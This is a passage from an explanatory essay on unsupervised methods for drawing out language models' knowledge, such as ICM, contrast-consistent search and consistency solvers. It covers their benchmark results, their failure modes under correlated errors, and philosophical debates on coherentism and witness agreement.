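| TruthfulQA | answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
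| GSM8K | solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Blog authorship | which of two posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | which of two responses is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label is one person's opinion. The blog test is there because models do much better on it than people, who got about 60% right.

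These results surprised the researchers, who repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers could not rule out that Llama's training data included the test questions. They point out that the pretrained models scored near chance when asked directly, but this is weak evidence that the questions were absent, since ICM is meant to bring out knowledge that a direct question does not.

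The table reports how well models trained on the labels performed, so it doesn't show how often ICM rejected the correct member of a contradictory pair. Wen and colleagues also randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and the model always did better with ICM's labels. ICM's wrong labels probably match the model's own judgments of what is correct, which would also make them hard for the same model to notice.

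ICM also produced 5,000 labels, each marking the better of two responses, for training a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. A second model was trained on these labels to score the chatbot's responses during training. On average, the chatbot did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The scoring model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of the scoring models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right.

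To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues made up a rule that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have discovered this rule without labels, so the test was impossible by design, but it shows that labels can be consistent with each other without being the ones someone wants.

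### What the rules add to mutual prediction

Most of the accuracy comes from mutual prediction, and the rules mainly stop the search from giving every claim the same label. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the best runs were often as good as before, but results varied more. Accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, while on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim.

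On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the rule is that two answers to the same question cannot both be true, so labelling every answer in the dataset "false" would not break it. On Alpaca, the rule is that exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" is true, so giving every comparison the same label breaks it on every pair. The rule is therefore a much stronger safeguard against uniform labels on Alpaca, where it was most needed in the search.

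### A labelling and its exact opposite

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presented *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), an earlier method that does not use mutual prediction. CCS relies only on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It uses the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text, rather than the model's answers.

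For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS feeds the model one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the word itself matters less. Then it trains a simple formula, or *probe*, to turn the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two versions are true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

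$$\bigl(p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" on the question about cats. The penalty is 0.01, and it stays the same if the two values are swapped. Swapping the values doesn't change the penalty on any other question either, so a probe that gets everything right can have the same penalty as one that gets everything wrong. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but its training objective doesn't determine which group is the true one.

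Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one, which requires the answer key. They add that conjunctions could in principle settle the question without labels, because swapping true and false changes the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation. If two statements come from opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group in which the probe places that conjunction should therefore be the false one.

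Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Putting a series of wrongly answered questions in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. On ICM's tests, CCS did much worse than ICM, scoring 63.0% on TruthfulQA, 67.0% on GSM8K and 53.0% on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues counted whichever of its two readings was more accurate.

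CCS can also find the wrong feature. Many properties of a text satisfy the negation rule, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that the most prominent one left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that CCS may instead detect whether a character in the prompt agrees with a statement.

Reversing every label on Alpaca would also break none of ICM's rules. The word "true" in the prompt distinguishes the two labellings, because the pretrained model has already learned how people use it. Wen and colleagues find that the labelling that favours honesty and correct code is more likely than its reverse. The word also seems to help ICM recover from a bad start. In one test on TruthfulQA, all the initial labels were wrong, but final accuracy dropped only moderately.

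### Why coherent answers might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of when such methods should work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ as

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

If the order of the questions doesn't matter, this is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. ICM differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to favour similar answers when there are so many examples that adding a few more hardly changes a prediction.

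The most coherent set can contain answers that are probably wrong, like the most probable set of verdicts in the whale example. In Qiu and colleagues' example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, more than to any other combination. But considered separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, so each would be right slightly more often than mayonnaise.

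In the main theorem, a learner has some correct labels and many unlabelled questions. It looks for answers that fit the known labels, with a penalty for answers that are improbable under some model. The theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, and this bound is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as the closest one available.

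The theorem makes the strong assumption that the order of examples does not matter. This is only roughly true of language models, and nobody has shown how large the resulting error can be. The guarantee also concerns rare, unusually bad outcomes rather than typical ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best guarantee can still perform worse than others in practice, and they did not compare theirs with alternatives.

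ICM receives no correct labels for its task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. That case has only a conjecture, based on the idea that the pretrained model has already learned enough correct information from its training text. One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that most false systems contradict what the model has learned, and that the true answers only have to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. This condition seems too weak, because the search looks for the most coherent set, and the true answers could be more coherent than average without being the most coherent.

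Experiments by Qiu and colleagues had mixed results. In one, Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly regenerated its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The answers became more alike, but the scientific ones took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose a setup in which this effect was especially clear.

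### Replications and stress tests

A much simpler procedure, *bootstrapping*, seems to produce labels about as good as ICM's. The model labels some examples, the program puts these in the prompt for the next round of labelling, and the process repeats. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared simple methods of this kind with correct labels on ICM's datasets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping's labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less computation. Bootstrapping, as that paper describes it, has no logical rules, which fits the finding that mutual prediction matters more than logical rules. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Fabien Roger co-authored both papers and the ICM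 study.

Canavan and colleagues then tested bootstrapping, CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models under harder conditions. They did not test ICM, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

In the first set of tests, the data contained a feature that the methods could follow instead of truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The researchers asked for the factual correctness of statements by politicians and other public figures, but nearly all the methods, including bootstrapping, produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. If two such statements contradict each other, a method like this could reject one because of its political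 leaning.

In the second set, the task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. With the larger Llama model, a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87. A few labels from a different task therefore helped more than consistency across the whole dataset.

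The third set mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed correct answer. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But their scores for the political claims were spread almost as widely, and so indicated nearly as much confidence as their scores for the mathematics. Combining several probes or adding labels from easier tasks sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three challenges.

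## When does the most consistent set keep a wrong answer?

The most consistent set of answers keeps a wrong one when the wrong answers together outweigh the right ones they conflict with. A solver that picks the consistent set with the greatest total weight tends to blame the wrong answer if four conditions hold:

- Each answer is more likely to be right than a guess would be.
- The errors are largely independent of each other.
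- The constraints are true.
- The weights reflect how reliable the answers are.

If a model's answers are less accurate than guesses, agreement among them is evidence that they are wrong. Suppose a model's yes/no answers about a popular misconception are right only 40% of the time, with independent errors. Three of its answers imply that a statement is true, and one implies that it is false. The chance that the three are right and the other is wrong is 0.4³ × 0.6, or 0.038. The chance of the reverse is 0.6³ × 0.4, or 0.086, so the single answer is right in 69% of such conflicts. The correct log-odds weight for each answer would be negative, but weights based on the model's confidence are never negative here, because a model that picks the option it considers more likely always has a confidence of at least 0.5.

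A false constraint, such as the rule that all birds fly, can make two correct answers conflict. If the solver can't break the constraint, every consistent set contains a mistake, whatever weights the answers have.

The weights don't need to be exactly right. If the constraints are unbreakable, multiplying every log-odds weight by the same positive number doesn't change which repair has the lowest total weight, so a model that is equally overconfident about everything on the log-odds scale does no harm. Uneven overconfidence can cause wrong answers to be kept, for example when a model assigns far too much confidence to misconceptions but not to plain facts. If the solver can break constraints, the overall scale of the weights also matters.

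### One mistake counted four times

Language models probably violate the independence condition more often than any other. Suppose a model correctly answers, with confidence 0.95, that a spider is an arachnid, but its other answers about spiders rest on the mistaken premise that a spider is an insect. It answers, with confidence 0.7 each, that a spider has antennae, six legs, compound eyes and a three-part body. Arachnids have none of these, so each wrong answer conflicts with the correct one.

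On the log-odds scale, the correct answer has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and each wrong one has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The result depends on how many of the wrong answers are in the set:

| Wrong answers | Their total weight | What the solver reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | the wrong answer |
| 2 | 1.69 | both wrong answers |
| 3 | 2.54 | all three wrong answers |
| 4 | 3.39 | the correct answer |

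The fourth wrong answer changes the result, although it adds no evidence. If all four answers depend entirely on the same premise, they are right or wrong together, so together they provide only as much evidence as one, a weight of 0.85. The odds then favour the correct answer by about 8 to 1, and asking more such questions doesn't change them. The solver counts the four answers separately, which gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 against the correct answer.

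Partly dependent answers fall in between. Batra and colleagues' formula for the number of effective voters extends to $n$ answers whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the four wrong answers count as 3.1 independent answers and their total weight falls to 2.6, so the correct answer would survive. With a correlation above about 0.29, wrong answers like these could not outweigh the correct one, however many there were. This correction is rough because the formula describes how much an average varies, not how much evidence the answers provide.

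None of the solvers from 2021 to 2023 makes such a correction. Mitchell and colleagues remove duplicate constraints before their solver runs, but the four conflicts about spiders are all different. To look for a shared premise without labels, one could add "a spider is not an insect" to the prompt and ask the questions again. Answers that change together probably depend on that premise. However, somebody has to suspect the premise first, and the added sentence could also change answers that don't depend on it.

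### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have a similar debate about *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces its modern form to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence, but the witnesses are unlikely to agree unless they are telling the truth, because a lying or mistaken witness could have told any of many stories. Lewis added that each report needs some initial credibility of its own.

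Both of Lewis's requirements matter, as a case with ten equally likely suspects shows. (*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* also uses suspects and witnesses, but these numbers are invented.) Each witness names one suspect, and whether one witness is right is independent of whether the others are. The table gives the chance that the suspect they all name is guilty:

| Witnesses who agree | Each right 20% of the time, errors scattered | Each guessing | Each right 20% of the time, all errors on one innocent suspect |
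|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 10% | 0.4% |

Witnesses who are usually wrong can be convincing together if they do better than guessing and make different mistakes. If their mistakes all point to the same innocent person, each additional witness makes that person's guilt look more certain even though it becomes less likely.

Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that the reports need no initial credibility. He thought that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only explanation left is that they are telling the truth. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and is a party to the debate, proved a more general version of Huemer's argument in 2002.

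The proof is short. Let $A$ be the statement that both witnesses report, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be their reports. If one report has no credibility, hearing it leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged. The witness must then be equally likely to make the report whether $A$ is true or false, so $P(E_1\mid A)=P(E_1\mid \neg A)$, and the same goes for $E_2$. If the reports are independent once we know whether $A$ is true,

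$$P(E_1,E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid A)\,P(E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid \neg A)\,P(E_2\mid \neg A)=P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg A)$$

Both reports together are then also equally likely whether $A$ is true or false, so they leave its probability unchanged too, as would a thousand such reports. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time regardless of the truth, agreement among its answers is worthless. But even slight credibility makes agreement useful. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of true statements and 50% of false ones, ten independent "yes" answers that bear on the same statement raise its odds by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

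One reply is that the proof assumes less credibility than BonJour did. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave $A$ with a probability of 0.5. With ten suspects, a report that raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5 is as likely to be wrong as right, but it multiplies the odds by nine. A second independent report of the same kind raises the probability to 0.9. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that this is an unusual meaning of "no credibility", since each report is good evidence by itself.

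Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* defends coherentism by arguing that coherentists reject only justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. They can still treat a witness as credible if their reasons for trusting that witness are themselves beliefs. This may rescue coherentism as a theory of justification, but it still requires witnesses to have some credibility apart from their agreement. For a model's answers, that credibility would have to come from something like the model's record on similar questions.

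A further group of results applies even when the reports are independent and credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of how well statements fit together always gives the higher score to the set that is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three statements whose order depends on how reliable the sources are. Here is an example with invented numbers, which give the chances before anyone asks the model:

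| False statements among the three | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% |
| one | 30% | 20% |
| two | 10% | 60% |
| three | 50% | 10% |

Suppose a model accepts all six statements. If it is half as likely to accept a false statement as a true one, set 1 has a 30% chance of being entirely true and set 2 has a 28% chance. If it is only a tenth as likely, the chances are 76% and 79%, so set 2 is now more likely to be entirely true. This is because a reliable model rarely accepts two or three false statements, so the main risk is a single mistake, which is more common in set 1. A measure based only on how the statements fit together must rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

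Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say the same thing and varies the probability that they are reliable. Some philosophers reply that the link between coherence and truth can be loose but still useful. The encyclopedia entry cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures of coherence.

These results mean that consistency scores alone aren't enough to compare the accuracy of two sets of answers. They don't rule out weighted solvers, which use the model's confidence as well as the links between its answers.

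### How often models make the same mistake

Lewis's argument requires wrong answers to scatter, and those of language models mostly don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took every pair of models on two public leaderboards and counted how often they chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
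|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because accurate models get most ordinary questions right, so the ones they miss have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

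Shared errors make agreement less reliable, and the effect is largest on hard questions. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 40% of the time, independently of the other. If each model picks at random among the wrong options when it errs, an answer they agree on has a 57% chance of being right. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as in HELM, that chance falls to 43%.

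More recent work finds even more similar errors on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. The study concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the answers recovers the right ones that the vote misses, but a majority vote is only one such way.

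Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, their average confidence scores were high, about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample is very small, and one comparison includes only 12 shared errors.

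Studies also define correlation differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts identical wrong answers as a share of cases in which at least one model is wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues include only cases in which both models are wrong. If two models each get 20 questions wrong, including ten that both miss, and choose the same wrong option on six of those ten, the rate is 20% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

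Errors within one model are also far from independent. Zhou, Fang and Zheng's figures for GPT-5.2 on pairs of logically equivalent problems imply that 30% to 35% of its answers were wrong. If the errors were independent, both answers would be wrong in at most about 12% of pairs, whether or not they matched. But GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to both problems in about 16% of pairs.

These figures come from answers to the same question or to equivalent ones. The spider calculation depends on the correlation between answers to different questions that share a premise, which none of these studies measured. That correlation could be lower, because different questions draw on different knowledge, but it is unlikely to be zero.

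### Labels behind the label-free methods

The solvers from 2021 to 2023 judge test questions without knowing the correct answers, but their designers used correct answers to other questions to choose the settings:

| System | Labelled data used to choose settings |
|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants |
| ConCoRD on images | 123,746 questions about 10,000 images |
| ConCoRD on Natural Questions | 1,576 questions |
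| REFLEX | the development set of EntailmentBank |
| Maieutic prompting | development sets of 402, 1,371 and 2,544 questions |

Kassner and colleagues nevertheless write that BeliefBank has no access to labelled data apart from the rules. In their image experiments, Mitchell and colleagues used about 18 times as many questions to choose two numbers as to run the final test. ConCoRD's statement converter also learned from BeliefBank's test facts and their correct answers. This probably didn't affect the results much, because ConCoRD uses the converter only to write sentences and always gives it the answer "yes".

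In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) call their method fully unsupervised, but they chose its settings by accuracy on the development sets and put six worked examples in each prompt. On Com2Sense, accuracy was 62.4% with one explanation for each side at the first level, 72.5% with three and 72.1% with ten. Still, tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, since accuracy on separate test questions was 2.5 points higher than on the development set for Com2Sense, 1.2 points lower for CSQA 2.0 and almost the same for CREAK.

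These settings reflect how far to trust the model's answers, which nobody knows for a new task without labels. ConCoRD's best value of β, which sets the weight of the model's own confidence, ranged from 0.07 to 0.80. In the Tbilisi example, the solver corrects the mistake only if β is below about 0.74. Both values that Mitchell and colleagues chose for BeliefBank would leave the mistake in place, but all the values they chose for the other tasks would correct it.

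Tuning a solver on easier questions, whose answers people know, could also lead it to trust the model too much on harder ones. The more accurate of two models had the higher β on BeliefBank and on images, but not on Natural Questions. Tuning for the highest consistency wouldn't work either, because a solver can always become more consistent by ignoring the model's confidence entirely.

If a task has no labels, you can borrow settings tuned on another task. Kassner and colleagues tuned REFLEX's nine settings on EntailmentBank and kept them for the other two tests. Consistency rose roughly as much on those two as on EntailmentBank's own test questions. But accuracy barely changed on any of the tests, so it's hard to tell whether settings tuned on one task also work on another for deciding which answer is wrong.

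A more cautious approach is to run the solver with a range of settings and reverse an answer only if every setting reverses it. This resembles Liberatore's rule for sources of unknown reliability, and it would leave the conflict over Tbilisi unresolved. It also does not protect against a shared mistake that the solver accepts under every setting.

If people can check a few answers, they should check the ones the solver would reverse. About 72% of ConCoRD's reversals that changed the score were improvements. If another solver did equally well, a random sample of about 40 such reversals would usually be enough to show that it does better than chance. For questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win a tournament, people can choose settings for new forecasts using past ones whose outcomes are now known.
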